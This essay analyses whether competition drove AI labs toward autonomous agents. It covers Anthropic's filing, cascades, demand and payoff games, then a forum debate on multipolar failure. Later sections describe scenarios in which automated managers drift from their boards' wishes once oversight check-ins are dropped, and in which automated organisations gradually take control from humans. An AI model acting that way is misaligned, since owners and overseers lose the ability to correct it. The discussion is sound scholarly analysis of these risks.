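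Anthropic was less direct about whether safety puts it at a disadvantage. According to Wang and Soni, it called its safety work "resource-intensive" in the September draft and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. Anthropic also warned investors that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar measures, according to NDTV Profit. These statements imply that a careful lab bears a cost that a careless rival can avoid. Thezvi reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Yet UA.News reports that Anthropic doesn't currently expect to do this safely without meaningful human oversight.

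This doesn't prove that competition caused Anthropic to build anything. The law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, and long lists are common, as the IPO specialist Jay Ritter told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* adds that SEC staff may ask a company to expand its list. Omitting a risk is generally more dangerous for a company than including one, and a company in almost any industry would warn investors about competitors. The filing is good evidence of what Anthropic's managers and lawyers thought could happen, but poor evidence of why the company launched a particular agent two years earlier.

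### Selection, and why technology can look inevitable

Bengio and colleagues claimed in 2025 that competition selects for more autonomous AI. This differs from managers giving in to pressure, because selection can work even if nobody changes their mind. It requires only that labs or products differ, that the more autonomous ones do better, and that the successful ones survive or are copied. Even if no manager changed course, the market could end up selling agents because the companies that refused to build them had gone out of business.

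Selection has hardly happened yet among the frontier labs. There are only a few of them, and none is known to have failed because it lacked an agent. Selection is easier to see among products, where new versions appear every few months. Few people noticed Gemini Spark, for example, while Muse quickly overtook more established assistants. But both are agents, so the comparison doesn't show that autonomous products outcompete non-autonomous ones.

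The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a more general theory, military–economic adaptationism, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argued that people have real choices about a particular design in a particular decade, but economic and military competition limits which choices last. Societies that turn down a useful technology tend to lose ground to those that adopt it, so the long-run result can look predetermined even though people made every decision along the way. Many scholars of technology dislike the idea that it develops along a fixed path, because detailed histories keep turning up choices that could have gone another way. Dafoe argued that these scholars and the determinists can both be right, at different scales.

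Japan's history with guns is a popular example. The Tokugawa government restricted gun-making for more than two centuries, while the country was isolated and faced little foreign threat. Japan rearmed rapidly after American warships arrived in 1853.

If Dafoe's theory applies to AI, it makes a stronger prediction about the next few decades than about 2024 to 2026, because two years is a short time for competition to eliminate the companies that chose differently. The theory also gives no reason to expect agents to win unless they give their makers or users an economic or military advantage. METR's findings are some evidence that agents give such an advantage in AI research.

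### Explanations without a loop

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) why organisations in the same line of work become so similar. Part of their answer was that when managers don't understand a technology well or can't tell which goals to pursue, they copy organisations that seem successful or respectable, whether or not the copied practice makes them more efficient. DiMaggio and Powell also pointed to professional staff who have similar training and move between employers, and to demands from organisations that a company depends on, such as its funders. All three sources of similarity exist in AI. The last can be part of a control loop, though, because funders who withdraw their money from an unusual company penalise deviation.

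Imitation probably explains some of what the labs did. It is a good explanation for why companies relabelled existing products as agents, and perhaps for why Microsoft chose the name Copilot Cowork after Anthropic's Claude Cowork. It is less convincing for the underlying technology, which takes a lot of time and money to build.

An information cascade is a more precise version of the same idea. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how sensible people can all make the same mistake by following one another. Suppose agents are equally likely to be a good business or a bad one. Each lab does a private study that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and then the labs decide in turn whether to launch an agent. Each lab can see what earlier labs decided but not what their studies found. If a lab considers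 the evidence evenly balanced, it follows its own study.

Labs A and B both launch, so lab C infers that both had favourable studies. Lab C's own study is unfavourable. The odds that agents are a good business are then

(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7) = 0.7/0.3

which is a 70% chance, and lab C launches despite its own study. Lab D can learn nothing from this, because C would have launched whatever it had found. D is therefore in the same position as C was, and so is every lab after it. Ten labs could end up selling agents on the strength of two studies. If agents were in fact a bad business, both of those studies would still be favourable 9% of the time.

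Cascades are fragile because they rest on little information. If someone published one unfavourable study as reliable as the labs' own, lab D would have reason to follow its own study again. Real labs also see more than their rivals' launch dates, since they can try the products, read the reviews and see how popular something like OpenClaw becomes. A cascade might explain a few months of hasty launches, but it is unlikely to have lasted two years.

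The remaining explanation is that a technical opportunity opened up to all the companies at about the same time. Researchers had published some of the main ideas well before the labs had products. ReAct, from Princeton and Google in October 2022, had a language model alternate between reasoning and actions such as searches. Toolformer, from Meta in February 2023, trained a model to decide when to use tools such as a calculator. Once models were reliable enough to take many steps in a row, any frontier lab could combine them with ideas like these. This would also explain why Google had probably started on Project Mariner before Anthropic released computer use.

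The explanations differ in what they predict if one frontier lab stays out:

| Explanation | What happens to that lab | What its rivals do |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for customers and capital | It loses existing business until it joins in or shrinks | They carry on and take its customers |
| Faster research | Its models fall months further behind each year, unless it uses agents privately | They carry on and pull ahead |
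| Imitation | It looks out of step but loses little | Some follow its example, if they admire it |
| Information cascade | It loses little and may turn out to be right | They reconsider, especially if it publishes its reasons |
| Shared opportunity | It misses a profit but keeps what it has | They carry on as before |

OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in summer 2026, but SpaceXAI and Meta still released new agents. This counts slightly against imitation and cascades as explanations, since OpenAI and Anthropic were the companies that others had most reason to copy. The evidence is weak because both companies were still selling agents.

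Competition and shared opportunity are harder to tell apart, since both predict that rivals will carry on if one lab stays out. They differ in what they predict for that lab, but hardly any lab with a frontier model has stayed out. Meta is the closest case, since it started late and its reputation recovered once it released Muse. But its models had also been behind, which could explain both its late start and its earlier poor reputation.

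The two explanations are compatible. The state of the technology determines when a lab could first sell a working agent, and competition affects how long the lab waits after that.

### Can a rich lab afford to stay out?

One reviewer of Critch's 2021 post objected that large companies can remain inefficient for years. Several of the labs seem able to do so. Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising, and their founders control most of the votes, so neither customers nor shareholders could quickly punish them for ignoring agents. Meta remained one of the richest companies in the world while it had no agent.

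Anthropic has no other business to fall back on, but according to thezvi, it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, out of the $141.1 billion it had ever raised. That would cover the $70.7 billion due by September 2027 almost twice over, even without the $84.6 billion it expected from its share sales. Its founders would keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters after the listing, so impatient investors couldn't easily replace them. But giving up agents for good would be much harder than delaying Mythos was, because Anthropic has promised its suppliers about $830 billion more, which it can pay only from future sales or new investment.

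Spare resources make the control loop slower and, in this case, harder to detect. Google and Meta built agents although they could have afforded to stay out for years. If competition was the reason, it must have worked mainly through losses that their managers expected. Anthropic similarly changed its safety policy in response to a situation that it said had not yet arisen. Because managers can respond to forecasts, a control loop that runs through people can correct a company before it has lost anything.

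The forecast that staying out would ruin a lab may be wrong, but if every lab believes it and builds agents, nobody will find out. Apple is in the best position to test it. It makes most of its money from hardware, so it can wait longer than Anthropic to see whether people stop buying iPhones because Siri can't do tasks such as booking a flight.

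## Are the companies simply selling what customers want?

By late 2026 the labs were selling agents that many customers wanted, especially businesses with programmers. But they had begun building agents by 2024, when few people could buy one that worked well, so they must have been betting on future demand, as companies often do with new products. Strong demand is also consistent with the move to agents being a RAAP, because customers choosing what they like best may be what keeps such a process going in the same direction.

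### The case for ordinary demand

Businesses pay people a great deal to write software, answer customers' questions and fill in forms. They will buy a product that does part of this work more cheaply. Labs that train similar models and sell to the same businesses therefore end up offering similar products, in this case agents, even when their founders have different convictions.

This also explains differences between the products. Meta, which serves mostly consumers, aimed Muse at household tasks. Anthropic did best with a coding agent, and MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue comes from businesses.

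Demand might even explain why the labs moved at about the same time. Suppose a business would pay a freelancer $600 for a job. Trying an agent first costs $20 for computing and $60 for someone to check the result, and if the agent fails, the business still has to hire the freelancer. If *p* is the agent's chance of success, trying it saves money on average when

*p* × $600 > $80

which means a chance of success above about 13%. Below that level the agent is a waste of money, and above it every business with such jobs has a reason to buy. These prices are invented, but customers of every lab face some threshold like this. Several labs with similar models could therefore find a market within months of one another without reacting to each other at all.

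The Remote Labor Index shows roughly how quickly success rates have risen. It measures how often AI agents produce work at least as good as a human professional's on real freelance projects. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. At the invented prices above, trying the agent first would have lost $65 per job in 2025 and saved about $168 in 2026.

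Industry analysts generally attribute Anthropic's growth to demand. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Rolfes says that "more customers are deploying more agents to complete more steps", and that Anthropic earns more as each task uses more text. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) also credits business adoption and Claude Code. When Anthropic announced a funding round in February 2026, it quoted Philippe Laffont of the investment firm Coatue, who thought its focus on coding agents had brought it closer to large-scale adoption. Laffont is a less independent source because he had money in the company.

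### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for treating AI as an ordinary, though very important, technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the idea that a technology determines its own future. As the journalist Derek Thompson summarised their view in May 2026, a "normal" technology can still do harm, because bubbles and powerful monopolies are also normal for a new technology.

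Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can race to the bottom on safety, and say it has happened many times, including in American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and garment factories. In each industry, companies could leave others to bear the harm from poor safety, and customers or workers couldn't easily tell which companies were careful. They argue that such a race ends once regulation makes companies pay for the harm they do. They worry more about races to deploy AI in particular industries than about races to develop better models, and they want separate rules for each industry.

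Narayanan and Kapoor also think careless companies sometimes lose out in the market even with little regulation. Waymo was cautious with its self-driving cars and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety helped cause these results. That is plausible, but they compare only four companies (the fourth is Tesla, whose case was undecided), and the penalty for Cruise came partly from a regulator.

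Uber's unit was also the one behind the fatal crash of 2018. Competition gave Uber a reason to switch off the emergency brake, and helped to punish the company only after somebody had died. A market that punishes unsafe products may offer little protection if the first accident is very large. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this problem for a company so powerful that its failure would do enormous damage, and they recommend preventing such concentrations of power.

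Social media is their counterexample. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and neither customers nor regulators did much about the possible harms. Researchers still disagree about what social media does to people, whereas after a car crash everyone can see whose car it was.

The harm AI agents cause could be easy or hard to trace. If an agent deletes a company's database, the company will know which product to blame. But if thousands of programmers accept slightly worse code from their agents, the people who later suffer a data breach may never find out why. The clearest test so far was the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was widely known to be responsible, but it isn't clear that OpenAI lost any customers as a result.

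Narayanan and Kapoor's other main claim is that people adopt technology slowly. They distinguish four stages, in which someone invents a method, companies develop products from it, people decide to use the products, and organisations make the wider changes that are then needed. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign them. The labs' move to agents belongs to the product stage, so it could happen quickly even if few people used the agents.

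Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, that "deployment is not diffusion". Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the labs were reluctantly accepting that they would have to build useful products and help people adopt them, instead of counting on superintelligence to remove every obstacle. They had noticed this change by August 2024, when, according to their website, they published *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good.* That was two months before Anthropic released computer use. On this account, the labs had impressive models, needed something people would pay for, and settled on agents as part of the answer.

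The 2025 essay described unreliability as a major barrier to useful agents, but that barrier is now much lower in programming and some freelance work. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) themselves call adoption in software engineering "exceptionally rapid", though they still expect slow effects on the economy as a whole. Narayanan (2026) said in July, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that their framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself.

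### What buyers have paid for

The best evidence of demand is that businesses keep paying for coding agents. Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months of its public launch in mid-2025, according to Futurum. By February 2026 it had passed $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the beginning of January. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) reports that the number of weekly users had also doubled, so spending per user had changed little and most of the growth came from new users.

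VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it hit a $30 billion revenue run rate* seems to exaggerate when it attributes the company's growth very largely to Claude Code. In February, Claude Code brought in about 18% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $14 billion. It accounted for at least a quarter of the $5 billion added since the end of 2025. Other companies also pay to run their own agents on Claude, so agents' full share must be larger, but these figures don't show by how much. Customers wanted other companies' agents too. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) credits Claude Code with 54% of coding by businesses, which leaves nearly half for others.

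The newest figures come from Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, up from about 950. Net revenue retention was roughly 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before, and they would not have done that if they had found the product useless.

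Revenue is still an imperfect measure of how much customers benefit. An agent that takes more steps to finish the same task costs more to run, so a customer's bill can grow faster than the benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Programmers still have to decide what to build and make sure it works. In another dataset, only 44% of the code that agents wrote ended up in what users saved to their projects.

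A 30% increase in releases could still be worth a lot, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to keep growing. They point out that people buy far more software when it gets cheaper, whereas they can eat only so much food. A business can therefore want coding agents without planning to lay off its programmers.

Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) suggests that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products might be nearing saturation. If so, labs that were simply meeting demand would be expected to release fewer new agents, while their debts would push them to keep selling. One quarter is too little evidence to judge by, though, and price cuts and discounts had reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million. Nolan thinks cheaper competing models may have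 forced these cuts, as should happen in an ordinary market.

Rolfes describes the revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Customers without a contract stay because they want to, which fits the view that the companies are selling what customers want. But these customers can also leave quickly for a competitor with a better agent, which increases competitive pressure.

### Did supply run ahead of demand?

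The timing doesn't fit well with a simple version of the demand explanation. When Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, the model was still far worse than most people at operating a computer. A year later, the best agent still failed nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The labs could see that people would pay for chatbots and could reasonably guess that they would pay for AI that did more, but the labs couldn't yet see many people paying for agents.

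The guess proved right within months in coding, but it took longer among consumers. The Information, a technology news site, reported that weekly use of ChatGPT agent fell from about 4 million paying subscribers soon after its July 2025 release to fewer than 1 million some months later. Early users of an unreliable agent are in effect helping to test it. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra mentions that people may not want to be guinea pigs.

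The interest in OpenClaw and Muse shows that some consumers wanted a personal agent once a more appealing one was available. It doesn't show how many kept using these agents, so the 2026 evidence weakens the impression left by ChatGPT agent but doesn't overturn it.

Many businesses were also disappointed at first. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or poor control of risks. That deadline is still a year away. Metavert Meditations' *The State of AI Agents in 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 McKinsey finding that only 6% of organisations attributed more than 5% of their operating profit to AI. *AI Adoption tells Two separate Stories* summarises a PwC survey of 4,454 chief executives, in which 30% said AI had increased their revenue over the previous year and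 26% said it had lowered their costs, but 56% had seen neither.

The McKinsey and PwC surveys covered AI in general, including chatbots, in a period before the best agents existed. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety* reports that fewer than one in five American business establishments used any AI in February 2026. Anthropic's customer numbers for September show that many more large buyers have appeared since then. These numbers show that businesses want agents, but not that a typical buyer has made money from them.

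Expectations seem to drive some of the buying too. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made them because of AI they had put to use. Customer demand explains the move to agents best if buyers know what they are getting, but in 2025, at least, many were betting on future agents, as the labs were.

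### Employers and workers can want different things

The customer for an office agent is usually an employer rather than the employee who works with it. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), by Shao and colleagues at Stanford University, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. Workers rated how much they would want an AI agent to do each task entirely, and AI experts rated how well current agents could do it. The workers favoured automation for 46.1% of the tasks, most often because it would free their time for more valuable work.

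The researchers then sorted the tasks into four groups by whether workers wanted them automated and whether agents could automate them. They matched start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a large investor in young companies, to the tasks those start-ups were trying to automate. About 41% of these matches fell in the two groups where workers had little desire for automation.

The mismatch is real but modest. Workers favoured automating slightly less than half the tasks, so start-ups that ignored workers' wishes would probably have matched them somewhat less well. The survey also predates the big improvements of 2026, so the experts' ratings of what agents can do are certainly out of date, and workers may have changed their minds after trying better agents. Finally, the survey covers start-ups, whereas the frontier labs sell general agents that employers can use for whatever they choose.

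Several economists have argued that markets favour automation more than they should. Brynjolfsson (2022) wrote that there were "excess incentives" to replace people's work instead of extending what people can do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argued that once automation pulls ahead of other approaches, the market favours further investment in it and neglects technologies that might create new work for people. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) blame economic incentives in part, but also the culture of computer science, which has long treated doing everything a person can do as the goal of AI. If they are right, employers' choices reflect what researchers decided to build as well as what employers wanted, since a business can't buy a collaborative tool that nobody has developed.

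### Why both kinds of market look alike

Even if demand explained every sale, the move to agents could still be a RAAP, because Critch counts economies as RAAPs. Someone who says that the labs are just responding to a market can therefore accept his account of the process, but if they mean that markets usually turn out well, they disagree with him about the danger.

Two small games show why it is hard to settle this by watching what companies do. Each of two companies either sells agents or holds back. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the company named on the left, and the second is its rival's. The numbers are invented. In the first game, competition is a trap:

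| Trap | Rival holds back | Rival sells agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Company sells agents** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the second, the companies are in an ordinary market that grows when both of them sell:

| Ordinary market | Rival holds back | Rival sells agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Company sells agents** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In both the trap and the ordinary market, each company does better by selling agents, whatever its rival does. In the trap, selling gives it 4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1. In the ordinary market, selling gives it 4 instead of 2, or 3 instead of 1. Both companies therefore sell agents in either game, so an observer who sees only that every company sells agents can't tell which game they are playing.

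In the trap, the companies would welcome an agreement that bound them both to hold back, because each would get 3 instead of 2. They would refuse the same agreement in the ordinary market, where each would drop from 3 to 2.

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) makes this difference part of his definition of what he calls a structural tragedy, which has five conditions: (1) there are several independent participants, (2) their choices harm others, (3) each does better by not cooperating, (4) all do worse than if everyone had cooperated, and (5) cooperation is hard to enforce. He argues that AI development meets all five. But the fact that every lab sells agents supports only the third condition, and the games show that the fourth doesn't follow from the third.

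The labs' own statements offer a clue about the fourth condition. Several leaders said in 2026 that they wanted the whole industry to slow down, which is what someone in a trap would say about the pace of development. None of them seems to have proposed that the labs jointly stop selling agents. So the labs may regard the race to build stronger models as a trap and the sale of agents as a good business. (It is easy to call for an agreement that nobody has written yet, so this is weak evidence.)

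In both games, selling earns a company the same extra amount whether or not its rival sells, 1 in the trap and 2 in the ordinary market. Neither game therefore has a control loop, which requires the pressure to sell to increase once the rival starts selling. To add one, suppose a company that holds back alone gets 0 instead of 1, because customers leave it for its rival. In the trap, selling is then worth 1 extra if the rival holds back and 2 extra if it sells. In the ordinary market, the figures are 2 and 3. Competition pushes a company that lags behind its rival to sell in both games, but only in the trap would the companies have preferred that neither sell.

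The move to agents can therefore be both a response to demand and a robust agent-agnostic process. Customers can want agents and companies can profit from them, and a company that holds back can still lose business until it joins in. The two explanations conflict only if demand is also supposed to mean that each lab would have built the same agents at the same time without rivals. Revenue figures can't establish that, because every customer who bought an agent in 2026 had several labs to choose from.

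Competition can trap buyers too. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that competition in legal services and scientific research is so strong that gains from AI lead to arms races with little benefit to society. If one side in a lawsuit uses agents to file twice as many documents, the other side needs agents to answer them. Both law firms pay for agents and neither gains an advantage, but in an AI lab's accounts their spending would look like healthy demand from satisfied customers.

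### Costs to people outside the deal

A market can also make both sellers and buyers better off while harming others. Take the ordinary market above and add invented payoffs for the buyers and for everyone else:

| | Both companies together | Buyers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Both sell agents | 6 | 3 | −8 | 1 |

The companies gain 2 and the buyers gain 3, so neither group has a reason to object. But other people lose 8, so the total falls from 4 to 1. If other people lost less than 5, selling agents would raise the total. Whether a market like this does more good than harm depends on how much other people lose, which doesn't appear in any company's sales figures.

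Narayanan thinks such costs are common in AI. In the Capitalisn't episode *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI*, he describes students' use of chatbots as an example of "privatized profits and externalized costs". The break-in at Hugging Face is an example involving agents, since a test that OpenAI was running for its own purposes harmed another company. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a finding that when users left an agent largely unsupervised, the resulting code introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. If that code ends up in a product, the flaws may harm the product's users.

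Workers may lose out too, though the evidence among programmers is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor looked for cases where AI had caused mass layoffs of software engineers and found other causes each time. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was responsible, and by late May 2026 only one company had said yes, accounting for 46 of about 25,000 workers. The effect on hiring is larger. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimated that the employment of software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Most of the people who lose out were never hired, so they don't appear in counts of layoffs. Some of them may have started businesses, which the study couldn't measure.

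In a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. People who think it is developing too fast may well use AI themselves, since someone can find an agent useful at work and still wish that the whole industry would slow down. A person caught in either kind of trap, or harmed by other people's agents, could reasonably wish for the same.

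The poll covered AI as a whole, so it can't show how many people object to agents in particular. It also measured opinions about harm, and people may overestimate or underestimate it. But it included people who have bought nothing, whose views sales figures alone would leave out.

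## Does a process that no company controls have to end badly?

A process that no company controls does not have to end badly. Competition can bring an industry to the same outcome whoever takes part, and that outcome may be good, or easy to reverse. The danger Critch described comes from a runaway process, one that nobody steers, that compensates for attempts to stop it, and that steadily reduces human control. A RAAP becomes a runaway process only under further conditions, which people have debated since he published his post.

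### What has to be added

The walk to the restaurant is a RAAP, but the walkers don't lose control of anything along the way, and they can all agree to go home. A process that recovers when one participant drops out won't necessarily survive a decision by everyone to stop. The pauses at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tested only whether the move to agents could recover from one company dropping out.

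Loss of human control is a separate matter. If an industry converged on agents that ask permission before every step, competition between their makers would leave people as much in charge as before. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the loss of control comes from competition to produce, which removes humans from one job after another because they are slow. Several readers thought the story also relied on an unstated assumption that the machines were failing the people they worked for.

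### Do the machines have to fail their owners?

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, made this objection in the comments. She thought the automated managers in the production web lacked intent alignment, the ordinary kind, in which an AI system tries to do what its user or owner wants. She accepted that well-aligned systems with different owners might still get stuck in outcomes that were bad for all of them. But the owners could ask their systems to design better ways of cooperating, so she thought it plausible that solving alignment for one owner at a time would also solve most of the coordination problems between owners.

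Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that a company whose software served its shareholders would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as much as it could. But its shareholders would receive the proceeds. He asked Critch when they would stop receiving them, and which machine's decision would be responsible. If food and oxygen ran short, he argued, an aligned system should work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. He also asked why a system that could see disaster coming wouldn't warn the board.

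Critch answered with a mechanism that the original post lacked. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects decisions that have strayed from what it wants. Companies that skip these meetings move faster, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach a deal, and Critch mentioned antitrust law as one obstacle. The owners lose control even though the system has followed its instructions throughout.

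Christiano didn't accept that such a system was aligned. To him, a system that keeps people satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what they really want was a standard example of misalignment. A machine that takes your property and returns it only if you check every day isn't aligned with you, regardless of how much effort checking takes.

Part of this dispute is about the word "alignment". Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and distrusted anyone who treated a high degree of it as perfection. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1 (it is practically zero). That warning is fair if each small error makes the next one worse. But if errors are independent and people can repair them, a system that gets 99.99% of its decisions right will make about 100 mistakes in a million decisions, which a company can survive.

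Critch and Christiano's underlying disagreement is about how much work a check-in takes. One commenter guessed that Critch imagined something a small team could do in a couple of days, whereas Christiano imagined an effort approaching that of training the system in the first place, and growing as systems became more capable. Both possibilities pose some difficulty for Critch's mechanism. If check-ins take little work, a board gains little by dropping them, so it would do so only under fierce competition. If they take a lot of work because the system drifts a long way between meetings, Christiano seems right that the system was the problem. The mechanism works best where a check-in takes little labour but is slow compared with the pace of business, as it would be if rivals closed deals in seconds and a board needed days.

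Another commenter partly supported Critch by questioning what it means to serve shareholders. Companies generally try to raise their share price, which isn't the same as making shareholders better off. Someone can own stock in a company that poisons the town where they live, or in two companies, one of which destroys the other. A machine that served such a company perfectly could leave its owners worse off. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, whom Critch's post quotes, had described a similar case in which a businessman, Bob, knowingly uses an AI system that makes his company thrive and takes the distant future for itself. The outcome required both a selfish Bob and a misaligned machine, so it is hard to attribute to either alone.

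Critch's explanation of why the production-minded parts of each company would win is less convincing. It relies on an idea from Wei Dai, another writer on the forum, that groups whose members share a single simple goal coordinate better than groups with mixed goals. The parts of each company that care only about output would therefore cooperate with one another and overwhelm the people they are supposed to serve. Christiano asked for an example and offered a counterexample. An American widget maker that freely shared its methods with Chinese widget makers would lose money, and competitors would drive it out of business. The competition that is supposed to drive Critch's scenario would thus punish the cooperation the scenario requires. Critch replied that two monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is true, but companies with human managers can do the same.

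### Would governments step in?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about catastrophic risks from AI, thought the production web left out the most powerful participants, national governments. In 2021 the United States produced more than $20 trillion of the world's annual output of about $130 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion. Such governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were at least honest, they would tell leaders that unregulated competition was likely to kill everyone, including the leaders. Only a handful of governments would have to agree, and each could give up a good deal and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman expected this to resemble the avoidance of nuclear war more than the slow, grudging response to climate change, because the leaders' own lives would be at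 stake.

Critch replied that he saw at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would each loosen their control over technology until humanity died out against its will. He put the chance of a world takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. He said both figures had fallen over the previous three years, partly because governments had begun to press for regulation. Elsewhere in the thread, he wrote that humanity was on track to fail at the bargaining needed to avoid the production web unless researchers made significant new progress on bargaining.

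A faster version of the production web, also in his post, shows why he thought governments might be slow to respond. Automated organisations that trade in a digital currency start a free housing programme. Robots and carpenters build 10,000 houses a day, rising to 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. Homeowners who might object receive free cars and yachts. Some officials worry, but the programme, unlike a pandemic, looks like good news, so nobody organises a response until the organisations have well-defended factories. Shulman's argument depends on somebody recognising an emergency. People may not recognise one while they are getting richer, although honest and capable advisers should still be able to.

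One commenter proposed a scenario in which well-meaning AI systems cause a catastrophe. Two countries hand military decisions to AI advisers that are loyal but bad at bargaining. The advisers sincerely believe that automatic threats are safe and persuade their leaders to adopt them. Then something triggers the threats. Shulman thought leaders were unlikely to delegate so much, irreversibly, to such incompetent systems, since an AI powerful enough to be worth trusting with nuclear weapons should be able to forecast the risk. The commenter replied that leaders might see the systems excel at other things and assume they were good at this too. That mistake is easy to imagine, and it doesn't require disloyal AI or much competition, though competition would make leaders hurry.

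Shulman and Critch disagreed less than they seemed to. Shulman wrote that competitive pressure was the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned AI systems "long enough leashes to bring catastrophe". He accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advice, but thought they probably wouldn't. He expected reasonably effective intent alignment to remove most of the danger.

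### One failure or two?

Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought the story needed failures of both alignment and coordination, and that it would no longer be very plausible if people eliminated either one or made it much less bad. Critch agreed.

How worrying competition is by itself depends on whether disaster requires both an alignment failure and a coordination failure, or just one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems have a 30% chance of seriously failing their owners and that companies and governments have a 40% chance of failing to coordinate. If disaster requires both failures and they are independent, the risk is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, and halving the chance of either failure halves it. If one failure is enough, the risk is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6), or 58%, and halving the chance of an alignment failure only lowers it to 49%. Shah's view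 corresponds to the first case. The two failures are probably not independent, because a lab in a hurry has less time to test its systems. That makes them more likely to happen together, but it doesn't make competition enough to cause a disaster on its own.

A later commenter on the post went further, replying to a reader who had praised Critch for showing that the problem "is not about agency". The commenter wrote that most of the problem *is* about agency, meaning AI systems that pursue goals of their own, and that the post encouraged people to work on the wrong thing. The commenter still thought the post was well written and accepted that there were important structural problems.

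The complaint that structural stories distract from the machines' goals has some force here because the products are agents. A chatbot that misunderstands its user gives a bad answer, whereas an agent may act on the same mistake for hours. As products become more autonomous, it matters more whether they do what people want and less which company sold them first. But someone who thinks agency is the main danger still has reason to ask why companies keep building more agentic systems. Structural stories try to answer that question, and they would distract from the machines' goals only if people treated them as a complete account of the risk.

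### How fast does competition remove other values?

Critch worried that organisations that aim only to acquire more resources tend to beat those that also care about something else, such as people having good relationships with their children. Christiano agreed that they would gain ground but thought it would happen very slowly. Suppose, he said, that the average person saves 99% of their income and he saves 95%, spending the rest on things he values. His share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

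Simple compounding gives an even smaller loss. Suppose everyone earns the same return, and each person's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income they save. If the average saving rate is *S*, then while the economy grows by a factor of *G*, the wealth of a person who saves at rate *s* grows by a factor of *G*^(*s*/*S*).

1. The saver's growth rate is 0.95/0.99, or about 96%, of the average.
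2. The saver's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^0.96, which is about 6,890 if one keeps more decimal places.
3. The saver's share is therefore 6,890/10,000, or 69%, of what it was.

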